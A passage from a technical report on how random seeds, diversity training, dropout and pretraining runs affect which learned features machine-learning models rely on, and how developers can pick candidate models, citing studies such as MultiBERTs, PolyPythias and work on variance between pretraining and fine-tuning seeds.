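
Penalising agreement has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the opposite answer to another still uses the same features. They penalise mutual information instead because it is as high for two models that always disagree as for two that always agree.

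With D-BAT, the second model can also learn to tell the unlabelled data from the training data, then match the first model's predictions on the training data and disagree with them on the unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that neither D-BAT nor DivDis was best in every case, and that the results depended strongly on how often the shortcut held in the unlabelled images. In the bird example, a developer would want one model that uses only shape and another that uses only background. If birds and cars are equally common, even this pair's scores depend on how often shape and background agree in the unlabelled images.

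| Images where shape and background agree | How often the two models agree | Mutual information between their answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

D-BAT penalises agreement, so its penalty for this pair is lowest when shape and background always conflict. DivDis penalises mutual information, so its penalty is lowest when they conflict half the time and reaches its maximum when they always conflict.

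The developer also has to find unlabelled data in which the shortcut fails, and data from another source may not work as well. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled images of cars and trucks with images of other things, such as frogs and cats, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 58.0 per cent. On the tumour images, it fell from 93.1 to 88.8 per cent when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut a model uses would have trouble choosing suitable data.

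### Random changes by dropout

A developer can also make candidates without any training. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* describes two ways to do this. One is to set each weight to zero with a small probability, and the other is to multiply each weight by a random number close to 1. Each repetition gives a new model, and the developer keeps those whose loss is within the tolerance.

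The dropout rate controls how many models pass. For a linear model fitted by ridge regression to uncorrelated features on a standard scale, the paper proves that a random copy stays within a tolerance ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 + λ)pM ÷ ε

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty and M is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. If λ is 0, M is 1 and ε is 0.01, a dropout rate of 0.1 per cent keeps at least 90 per cent of the copies within the tolerance. The paper also has a bound for deeper networks, which loosens quickly as layers are added.

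On six small tables of financial and medical data, dropout produced each model 29 to 306 times faster than retraining. At the same loss, the dropout models usually disagreed more than models retrained with different seeds. Hsu and Calmon's weight adjustments, described earlier, produced the most variety but were over a thousand times slower than dropout.

These networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The paper cautions that in very large model classes, dropout may find only models close to the original and do worse than retraining. It suggests first retraining a few models, then applying dropout to each.

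The ellipsoid helps explain why random changes are a poor way to remove a specific fault. If a developer picks changes at random, evenly over the ellipsoid's surface after rescaling it to a sphere, the typical change in one input's score is the largest possible change divided by √d. With d = 2,048 features, the largest possible change is 6.4 and the typical change is 0.14. Dropout doesn't pick changes exactly this way, but its changes aren't directed at any particular input either. DFR can change the relevant scores much more because it uses the balanced set to choose the direction.

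Dropout may be more useful for comparing existing models. The paper makes dropout copies of five networks trained with different seeds and selects the network whose copies disagree least. That network's answers depend least on small changes to its weights, but it could still rely on a shortcut.

### Language models

Kirichenko and colleagues' MultiNLI and CivilComments models were versions of BERT, so DFR can work for classifiers built on a language model. DFR would also take little compute with a much larger language model. Recording the features of 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each with a 70-billion-weight model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which costs roughly 30 cents by Denain and Wu's formula with the same utilisation and rent as before. A developer could then fit any number of final layers to those features, for example to build a filter that detects harmful requests.

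The final layer of a chat model is harder to repair by retraining on a balanced dataset. It scores every token in the vocabulary, so with 4,096 features and 128,000 tokens it has about 524 million weights. The model also uses it to write every token, so a change meant to affect refusals could affect all its other text. And to build a balanced dataset, the developer must define groups, which is much easier for images of birds on different backgrounds than for conversations.

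The 2026 experiments with language models described earlier mostly used small adapters such as LoRA rather than new final layers. Adapters change the activity inside the network, so they can alter the features. They take more compute to train than a new final layer because each training step runs the whole model forwards and backwards. This takes about four operations per weight per token, compared with six for ordinary fine-tuning and two for recording features once.

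Training adapters with different seeds may not produce a useful pool of candidates, since the one run that stood out among Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three had failed. Candidates would at least be easy to store if adapters do little more than add one fixed vector per layer, as Gröger and colleagues' results suggest. For a model with 40 layers and 4,096 features per layer, each candidate would have about 164,000 numbers and take less than a megabyte, so a developer could store thousands and load any of them into the same model for testing.

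The diversity methods could in principle be used to train deliberately different adapters. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on MultiNLI sentence pairs as well as on images, but that task has only three possible answers. For a chat model, the developer would first have to sort replies into categories, as when measuring churn, and then collect prompts for which the training data don't determine the right reply.

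## Published sets of models pretrained from several seeds

The candidates in the last section all start from one finished model, so they share its pretraining. Independent pretraining runs avoid this, and a few research groups have published sets of models pretrained with the same recipe but different seeds. A developer who downloads N of these models needs only N(F + E) of compute.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. The Mistral project likewise pretrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with five seeds at each of two sizes. The largest set of runs is in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It added nine seeds at each of the five smallest sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models that had one run per size, each on a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The added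 runs produced about 7,000 new checkpoints. The three-seed runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* are fewer but larger.

| Release | Weights per model | Runs | What differs between runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110 million | 25 | Starting weights and data order | Final models, plus 28 earlier ones for 5 of the runs |
| Mistral GPT-2 | About 120 and 350 million | 5 per size | Seed | 600 per run |
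| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size, with the original | Starting weights and data order; six extra runs at 160 million change only one of the two | 154 per run |
| Pre-pretraining runs | 3 billion | 3 for each of two recipes | Starting weights and data order | Public |

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also uses two other families, Delphi and DataDecide, whose models differ only in their seed. It uses DataDecide models trained on two text collections, C4 and Dolma. DataDecide was built to test how well small runs predict which training data will suit a larger model.

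The PolyPythias paper doesn't state a licence, so a company that wants to build on these models should check the terms on each download page.

### A recipe or one run

An outsider can't tell from a single published model whether a trait comes from the training recipe or from luck in that run. The 3-billion-weight models are a good example. They come from a test of pre-pretraining, which means training a model briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training it on text. The researchers trained an ordinary model and a pre-pretrained one from each of three seeds. The table gives the difference between the two.

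| Seed | Average of ten ordinary benchmarks | Grammar (BLiMP) | Loss when repeating an earlier list of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.073 |
| 2 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +0.014 |
| 3 | +1.7 | +0.9 | −0.040 |

The gain on ordinary benchmarks is nearly the same for every seed, so it probably comes from the recipe. The effect on grammar changes sign between seeds, so someone with only the third pair of models might have concluded that pre-pretraining improves grammar, and someone with only the first that it does slight harm. The loss on repeated lists fell for two of the three seeds.

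*The MultiBERTs* introduces a statistical method for this problem, the Multi-Bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap resamples only the test items, so its margin of error describes one particular model. The Multi-Bootstrap also accounts for variation between pretraining runs, so its margin of error applies to the training recipe.

Outside teams can also use the releases to check findings from a single model. *Start Making Sense(s)* first studied two Pythia models to find the parts that help identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word, then used the nine extra Pythia-14M seeds to check whether those parts appear at the same time and in the same place in every run. Having several runs also makes it easier to leave out a faulty one. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) excluded one of the five Mistral seeds because of a known problem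 with the larger model trained from it.

A fault shared by every run is also stronger evidence about the recipe when there are more runs. If 11 per cent of a recipe's runs avoided a fault, all 25 MultiBERTs would have it only about one time in twenty. For the three 3-billion-weight models to share a fault that rarely, 63 per cent of runs would have to avoid it.

### Steady training and two bad runs

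PolyPythias models of the same size trained in much the same way whatever the seed. Accuracy began to rise after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and ended at similar levels, with two exceptions. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to measure how much information about grammar and meaning the models' internal activity contained, and these results changed similarly during training across seeds.

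The models' individual answers differed more. On two sets of school science questions, the researchers compared each seed's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's κ. This has the same formula as the κ described earlier, but two models agree only if they choose the same option. κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models may all have been choosing the same wrong options, and then settled at about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that models with nearly equal accuracy disagree on 37.5 per cent of the questions. Much of this disagreement probably comes from small models guessing, so it isn't evidence that they solve the questions differently.

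Scores on tests of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' actual bias differed less. A developer who kept the model with the lowest bias score might only be selecting for measurement error.

To find bad runs, they compared final accuracy on four tasks where every model did better than guessing. For each task and model size, they flagged any run that scored more than 2 standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. This flagged only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights.

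The rule is weak evidence by itself. Five sizes, ten seeds and four tasks give 200 scores, and if these were normally distributed, about seven would fall outside the range by chance. The rule can also miss failures when a recipe fails often, because bad runs shift the mean and widen the standard deviation. If eight of ten runs have the same score and the other two are equally worse, those two are exactly 2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule doesn't flag them. With three equally bad runs, each is only about 1.5 standard deviations below.

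Two other signs make it much clearer that seeds 3 and 4 went wrong. They were the only runs with sudden spikes in the training loss, and they also had unusual "training maps". To draw these maps, van der Wal and colleagues measured properties of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which represents a series of measurements as a sequence of a few unseen stages, here five. Stable runs went through the stages in order. The two bad runs entered the third stage early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to an earlier one. These departures began long before the runs' accuracy dropped.

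The maps are less useful for stopping bad runs early. Van der Wal and colleagues predicted each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each stage. These counts explained 99 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.99) at 410 million weights, but between 3 and 75 per cent at the other sizes. Because the five counts have a fixed total, only four can vary freely, and four random numbers fitted to ten runs explain 44 per cent of the variance on average. The 99 per cent figure is probably due largely to the two bad runs. Reliable predictions also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so stopping a bad run at that point would save only 16 per cent of its compute.

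### When seeds converge and diverge

Accuracy and κ use only the models' answers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) instead compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models give to every possible next token. For five seeds at each model size, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over 4,662 positions in held-out text. They found that training went through four phases.

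| Training steps | Differences between seeds | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changed | Giving all tokens similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | Shrank quickly | Learning how common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Grew quickly | Starting to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Shrank slowly | Getting better at using text from much earlier in the passage |

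The loss fell throughout training, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models were all improving while becoming less alike. Larger models converged faster in the last phase. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began.

The models ended up close together on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They stayed further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than they started. This may help with selection, since stress tests often use unusual inputs, but a shortcut doesn't necessarily fail on an input just because it contains a rare word.

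Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern on the grammar test BLiMP. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERTs, which has no checkpoints early enough to show the first two. The study used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so its models with 410 million weights included seed 3, one of the two bad runs. That run may have made models of that size look less alike than they usually are.

### Larger models

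If larger models converge faster, seeds might matter less at the sizes that companies deploy. The evidence above 410 million weights is mixed. The three ordinary 3-billion-weight runs described earlier had almost the same average on ten benchmarks. They differed more on individual benchmarks, but these differences partly cancel in the average because a seed that does worse on one benchmark often does better on another. The first seed was worst on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, with 32.0 against 34.0 for the third, but best on questions about social situations, with 42.9 against 41.4.

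The models from the three seeds scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3 on grammar. Most of the variation came from two of the twelve groups of sentences in BLiMP. Scores differed by up to 6.9 points on quantifiers such as "every", and by up to 8.0 points on words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context. On sentences that test which noun a pronoun can refer to, scores differed by at most 0.1 points.

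Part of this variation probably comes from when the models were tested. BLiMP scores moved up and down a good deal within a run, so each score is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. In six of 12 comparisons between pre-pretrained and ordinary models, using the last checkpoint instead of this average changed which model scored better on grammar. A developer who picked the one of the three seeds that scored best on grammar could find that its lead disappeared after a little more training.

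*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much more variation. Eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, differed greatly in benchmark accuracy. The differences were still substantial when only the starting weights changed. Loss was relatively stable, as were scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

The number of runs explains some of the contrast. On average, the gap between the best and worst of eight normal draws is about 1.7 times the gap for three. Averaging over six checkpoints also smooths out fluctuations in the 3-billion-weight runs, and the researchers who trained those models suggest that large batches kept results from different seeds close by making each step less random. These results don't show how much seeds would matter for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

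Representations may vary less across seeds than scores do. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained a model from three seeds for 10 billion tokens and used CKA to measure how similar each layer was to the others in the same network. The pattern of similarity between layers was almost the same for all three seeds, but this comparison doesn't test whether the networks behave alike.

### Using the published models as candidates

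MultiBERTs is the easiest set for a developer to use as a candidate pool, because people still build classifiers on models of that size. The developer can fine-tune all 25 models on the task and keep the one that does best on a stress test. If one pretraining run in twenty avoids a fault, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one of the 25 does, compared with the 40 per cent calculated earlier for ten candidates and 14 per cent for three.

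These sets are much less useful to a developer who needs a chat model. A model with 70 billion weights is about 170 times the size of the largest PolyPythias model, and no PolyPythias seed would match its ordinary performance. The published runs also stop after pretraining, so the developer would have to train every candidate to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the differences from pretraining may shrink or grow during that training. A developer with an unusual recipe, such as one that uses private data, can't get candidates for it from someone else's seeds.

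Varying only the seed also limits the candidates to solutions that one training recipe tends to find. Changing the recipe can have much larger effects. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the starting weights, which changing the seed does not alter. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, although every model fitted the training images almost perfectly. The range was only 4.3 points with Adam and zero with a well-tuned version of gradient descent.

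Much of the extra variety in that experiment comes from worse models, which a developer would discard for low held-out accuracy. A more useful pool would combine recipes that work about equally well. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* also uses such sets, including models with small changes to the recipe and pairs of similar size from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Such a pool adds variety, but the developer can no longer tell whether a difference between models comes from the recipe or the seed.

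### Who could pay for a larger set

Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because their compute, donated by the company Stability AI, was limited. A set at 3 billion weights would not be very expensive. One ordinary run at that size, on 21 billion tokens, took about 1,136 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $2,300 per run, or $23,000 for ten seeds. Ten runs of 100 billion tokens would cost about $108,000 if the cost rises in proportion.

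Universities can already get this much compute from public programmes. The pre-pretraining researchers used national or European supercomputers in Britain, Italy, Germany and Japan. Their experiments on models with 3 billion weights used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, enough for some 50 ordinary runs of 21 billion tokens. They used most of these tokens to compare recipes and data, and repeated only one combination of model size and data with new seeds.

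The cost rises quickly with model size. Denain and Wu's formula, with the same utilisation and rent as before, gives about $14 million for training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Ten seeds would cost about $140 million, which only a large company or a government could pay.

A set between these extremes already exists. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models from different seeds in 2024, using the design of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Each run used 210 billion tokens, which would cost about $20,000 by the same formula, or $200,000 for all ten. The models were still not public when van der Wal and colleagues wrote. Madaan and colleagues analysed 21 checkpoints from each run. All 210 would take up about 3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so releasing them would cost very little compared with training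 a new set.

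## How much pretraining fixes and fine-tuning can still change

A developer can fine-tune one pretrained model many times, but every version will share whatever pretraining has fixed. To measure how much pretraining fixes, researchers need several models pretrained with the same recipe, such as the published sets described above, and must fine-tune each one several times.

### The nested design

In a nested design, researchers pretrain a model K times with different seeds and fine-tune each result M times, again with different seeds. They then test all K × M models. The usual way to analyse the scores is a model with two levels:

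score = μ + a + b

Here μ is the recipe's average score, a is the effect of the pretraining run, which all its fine-tuned versions share, and b is the effect of the individual fine-tuning run. If a has variance σ_P² and b has variance σ_F², the intraclass correlation is

r = σ_P² ÷ (σ_P² + σ_F²)

It is 0 when the pretraining seed has no effect and 1 when the fine-tuning seed has no effect. It also equals the correlation between the scores of two models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run.

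Suppose three fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model score 40, 42 and 44, and three versions of another score 60, 62 and 64. Nearly all the variance lies between the two pretraining runs, so r is about 0.98. If the scores were instead 40, 50 and 60 for the first model and 42, 52 and 62 for the second, the two averages would differ by less than chance typically produces, so the estimate of r would be 0.

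When a developer fine-tunes one pretrained model N times and keeps the best, all N scores contain the same a, so only differences in b help. If both effects follow normal distributions, the expected gain over the recipe's average is c·σ_F, where c is the expected best of N standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). With N independent pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once, the expected gain is c·√(σ_P² + σ_F²). Dividing the first by the second gives

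gain from one pretraining run ÷ gain from N pretraining runs = √(1 − r)

This is the earlier formula for checkpoints with correlated scores, with r as the correlation. The table applies it to ten candidates, using values of r from the experiments described below. The last column instead gives the chance that at least one of 20 candidates passes a test that 5% of the recipe's models would pass.

| r | √(1 − r) | Expected best of ten, in standard deviations above the mean | Independent runs with about the same gain | At least one of 20 passes |
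|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.54 | 10 | 64% |
| 0.16 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 8 | 52% |
| 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.29 | 6 | 44% |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 4 | 32% |
| 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 3 | 22% |

Trying several fine-tuning seeds is still useful when pretraining accounts for about half the variance, because the gain depends on the square root of the variance that remains. As pretraining accounts for more of the variance, the chance of passing a strict test falls faster than the gain does. At r = 0.74, most pretrained models produce no passing version in 20 fine-tuning runs, while a few produce several.

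### What extra fine-tuning seeds cannot measure

Researchers also use repeated runs to estimate how well a recipe works on average. *On the importance of multiple training seeds* splits variance the same way for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model.

Machine unlearning researchers often train one model and repeat only the unlearning step with new seeds. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) shows that this practice gives a reliable average only if the training seed makes no difference.

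The reason is clear from the variance of an average over K pretraining runs with M fine-tuning runs each:

σ_P² ÷ K + σ_F² ÷ (K·M)

Only more pretraining runs reduce the first term. At r = 0.74, the average score of 100 fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model has about 0.74 times the variance of a single score. The average score of two models from separate pretraining runs has 0.5 times the variance of a single score, so it is the better estimate.

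A single pretraining run can also score poorly by chance. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) examined versions of BERT that process images as well as text. The first pretraining run of one of them, LXMERT, scored 10 points below LXMERT's average on a test of matching text to photographs. With only that run, a researcher could have wrongly blamed the training recipe for the low score.

Sharing a pretraining run helps when comparing two fine-tuning methods. A developer can apply both methods to the same pretrained models, so that *a* largely cancels out of the difference. *The MultiBERTs* calls this a paired design.

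### One hundred models from five pretraining runs

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes an experiment with five BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier. They did the same for two other tasks, rating how similar two sentences are and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

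They summarise the results with the F statistic, which compares the variance between pretraining runs with the variance within them. On average F is close to 1 + M·σ_P² ÷ σ_F², which rearranges to

r ≈ (F − 1) ÷ (F − 1 + M), with M = 20

The paper's main text puts the variance between pretraining runs in the numerator of F, but its table captions put it in the denominator. The main text must be right, because D'Amour and colleagues interpret large values as a sign of differences between pretraining runs, and their p-values match the standard F statistic.

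| Test | F | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 1.71 | 0.03 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 20.18 | 0.49 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 0.16 |
| MNLI with added spelling errors (same kinds of text) | 25.11 | 0.55 |
| MNLI with irrelevant negations (same kinds of text) | 19.62 | 0.48 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 0.36 |
| Sentence similarity, accuracy | 5.66 | 0.19 |
| Sentence similarity, gender correlation | 9.66 | 0.30 |
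| Pronouns, accuracy | 48.98 | 0.71 |
| Pronouns, gender correlation | 7.91 | 0.26 |

Naik and colleagues (2018) created the tests with spelling errors, negations and numbers by altering sentence pairs in ways that should not confuse a model that understands the sentences. Gender correlation measures how closely a model's associations between professions and gender follow the share of women in each profession in the United States.

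Five pretraining runs give only rough estimates of r. If the scores follow the two-level normal model, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.03 to 0.67 for HANS, 0.10 to 0.80 for gender correlation in sentence similarity, and 0.28 to 0.91 for spelling errors. D'Amour and colleagues doubt that their data meet the assumptions of a formal F test.

The HANS result suggests that changing only the fine-tuning seed produces most of the variation on that test. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, which shared one pretraining run, had a standard deviation of 12 points on the HANS sentences where word overlap misleads. If r is 0.16 for those models too, separate pretraining runs would raise the standard deviation to only about 13 points. At the upper end of the interval for r, they would raise it to 21 points, so the data don't rule out a large benefit from separate pretraining.

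Gender correlation also varied a good deal among models from the same pretraining run. Across all 100 models, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.51 for pronouns. D'Amour and colleagues found that some of the 20 versions of one pretrained model treated "man" and "nurse" as contradictory and others did not. Results also varied with the pretraining seed. The five pretrained models' scores on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes that needs no fine-tuning, spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, which differed in size, design and training data.

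Differences between models can be small even when r is high. On MNLI with other kinds of text, pretraining accounted for about half the variance, but all 100 models scored between 83.8 and 84.7 per cent, so a developer would gain almost nothing there from varying either kind of seed. Because r ranges from 0.03 to 0.71 in one experiment, its value for one behaviour is a poor guide to its value for another.

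### Networks that learn a map

Yang and Park found a much stronger effect of pretraining in the experiment described earlier, in which 278 small networks learned about the geometry of cities. The networks were given only codes for the 5,175 cities, not their coordinates, so each had to learn its own internal map. Each fine-tuning example used cities from only one region, either the Americas or the rest of the world, while the test mixed cities from both.

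Yang and Park treat a score above 0.205 on the mixed test as evidence of real generalisation. They set the threshold there because any answer within 10 degrees counts as correct, and networks with no common map of the two regions scored up to 0.20.

| Score on the mixed test | Networks |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| 0.205 or less | 216 |

Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each to compare the two kinds of seed. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds, and r was 0.736. With 43 pretraining runs, this estimate is much more precise than D'Amour and colleagues', with an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.82 under the same assumptions. A separate grid of seven networks with 14 fine-tuning runs each gave an r of 0.899, but that value is inflated because Yang and Park picked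 those seven to include both very good and very bad networks.

For the random sample, the standard deviation of a single score is √(0.036² + 0.021²), or about 0.042. The expected best of ten independent runs is about 0.06 above the mean (1.54 × 0.042). For ten fine-tuning runs on one pretrained network, the expected best is about 0.03 above the mean (1.54 × 0.021).

Both figures rest on a normal distribution, which fits the 278 networks poorly because a few scored far above the rest. The formula therefore probably understates how much a lucky pretraining seed can improve the score. The model also assumes that fine-tuning seeds matter equally for every network, but they did not. In the grid of seven, the two worst networks never scored above 0.10 in 14 attempts, while one network near the boundary had a median of 0.13 and a best score of 0.31. Repeated fine-tuning can produce a much better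 result from a network like that one, but a developer with a single pretrained model can't know in advance whether it will respond that way.

### Finding a good pretraining run early

Pretraining loss did not help to identify the 15 good networks, those that scored 0.30 or more, and its correlation with the test score was only −0.41. Yang and Park took a checkpoint from each of 266 runs at the point where its held-out loss reached 0.960, and fine-tuned those checkpoints. Their scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, so small differences in loss don't explain the variation. These scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the finished networks. Some runs had reached that loss after little more than a third of training, so their eventual scores were largely settled by then.

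Neither the starting weights nor the data order set by a seed made a run good by itself. Yang and Park took ten runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data order of every other, which gave 90 new pretraining runs. A run's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). Only two of the 90 combinations scored 0.30 or higher, and both beat the two runs they came from. A developer therefore can't expect a good set of starting weights to work as well with a new data order.

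Two checks that take little compute did better than the loss. One passes test questions through the pretrained network once and fits a linear formula to predict the answer from the network's internal activity. The 27 networks where this worked best included seven of the 15 good ones, compared with one or two expected by chance.

The other check changes how fine-tuning works. Yang and Park added a penalty for changing the network's internal activity, which they call representation regularization. Under ordinary fine-tuning, most networks learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions of the same kind, whether or not they could handle the mixed test. With the penalty, networks with a poor map could no longer learn the task by reshaping that map, and their accuracy on the ordinary questions fell. A randomly chosen network that generalised then scored higher on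 those questions than one that didn't about 95 per cent of the time. Held-out accuracy is usually uninformative here, but it becomes useful when fine-tuning can't change much of what the network learned in pretraining.

### Copying what pretraining learned

To test whether the internal map causes the differences, Yang and Park gave networks the true coordinates of each city throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Giving each city a fixed but wrong pair of coordinates left the score at 0.17.

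They then tried to move a good map from one network to another. The method, representation distillation, continues pretraining the weaker network with an added penalty:

penalty = ‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the weaker network's fifth-layer activity for a text x, and h_teacher(x) is the stronger network's activity for the same text. The penalty stays in place during the fine-tuning that follows. With this method, the scores of two poor networks rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them instead to copy the stronger network's output probabilities brought their outputs closer to it but left their scores at 0.07. The weaker networks therefore needed what the stronger one had learned internally, which they did not get from copying its outputs.

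Both stages were necessary. When Yang and Park distilled first and then fine-tuned without the penalty, one network reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13. Extra pretraining of the same length without distillation gave 0.10. Even the best distilled networks stayed far below the 0.90 possible with true coordinates.

Distillation also helped where fine-tuning failed. Some networks had pretraining data in which no statement related the Americas to the rest of the world, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs on them exceeded 0.205. Adding the missing statements after pretraining did not help in any of 25 runs. Distilling the map of a network trained on mixed statements into one of these networks raised it to 0.32.

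Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment with language models, using the ten seeds of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M from the PolyPythias release. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then tested whether the models could name the country a person lives in when fine-tuning had included only the two separate facts. With one fine-tuning run per pretraining seed, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the 160M models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the 410M models. These ranges mix the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and the 410M models include the two whose pretraining went wrong.

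They then distilled from stronger seeds into weaker ones. The table compares this distillation with ordinary fine-tuning and with a control that only keeps the model close to its own pretrained state. The figures for the larger models cover several settings in the deep layers.

| Weaker model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Control | Distillation from a stronger seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, worst seed | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
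| Pythia-410M, first weak seed | 0.28 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M, second weak seed | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.48 to 0.55 |

Distillation from early layers added little or nothing, and too strong a penalty did harm. The results are evidence that useful differences between pretraining seeds exist in real language models, though only on an artificial task and in models far smaller than commercial ones. A developer could use distillation to improve a weaker model with a good published one, but would need access to the stronger model's internal activity. Yang and Park also tested only pairs of the same size.

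### Why another experiment found the opposite

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning seeds mattered more. They pretrained BERT at five sizes with ten seeds each, and fine-tuned every model five times on MNLI and two other tasks. The table gives the share of ordinary MNLI questions on which two models differed. The last column gives the share of the variance on individual questions that comes from pretraining.

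| Size of BERT | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | Different pretraining and fine-tuning | r for individual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.32 |
| Small | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.32 |
| Medium | 8.0% | 10.7% | 0.26 |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 0.19 |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 0.14 |

Models from different pretraining runs were also fine-tuned separately, so the middle column includes both effects. For the largest models, a new pretraining seed added only 1.5 points to the 8.6 that fine-tuning alone produced. Across all three tasks, Zhong and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning causes two to eight times as much variance as pretraining.

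The conflict with Yang and Park arises partly because Zhong and colleagues measured individual questions, where many of the differences are borderline cases that flip at random and cancel out in a total score. If each model's right and wrong answers varied independently from question to question, total accuracy on about 9,800 questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, and the observed standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 points.

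A small effect that pushes many answers in the same direction adds up across a test, while independent variation mostly averages out. Suppose a stress test has 1,000 questions, and fine-tuning gives each answer a variance of 0.04, independently of the others. Pretraining shifts the chance of a correct answer on every question by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Pretraining then accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance on an individual question but 91 per cent of the variance in the total score, because the variation from fine-tuning averages out to a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. A developer who chooses by total score should therefore estimate r from total scores.

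The effect of pretraining also depends on the task. MNLI's ordinary questions resemble the fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning teaches the behaviour directly. D'Amour and colleagues found that pretraining had almost no effect on that test (r = 0.03). In Yang and Park's experiment, the fine-tuning examples never combined the two regions, so success depended on whether pretraining had already put them on one map.

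Model size may also contribute. Yang and Park's networks were smaller than the smallest BERT in the table, and the effect of pretraining on individual MNLI questions shrank as BERT models got larger. On the other tasks, Zhong and colleagues found a consistent decline only between the two largest sizes. But size can't be the whole explanation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 safety-trained models with a billion weights each. Refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between models that differed only in their post-training seed and at 0.81 between models from different pretraining seeds.

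### Dividing a budget between the two kinds of seed

A developer with only one pretraining run can measure σ_F but not σ_P. If twenty fine-tuned versions all get similar scores on a stress test, either the recipe always produces that behaviour or this pretraining run has fixed it. The developer needs at least a second pretraining run to tell which, and many more to estimate r reliably.

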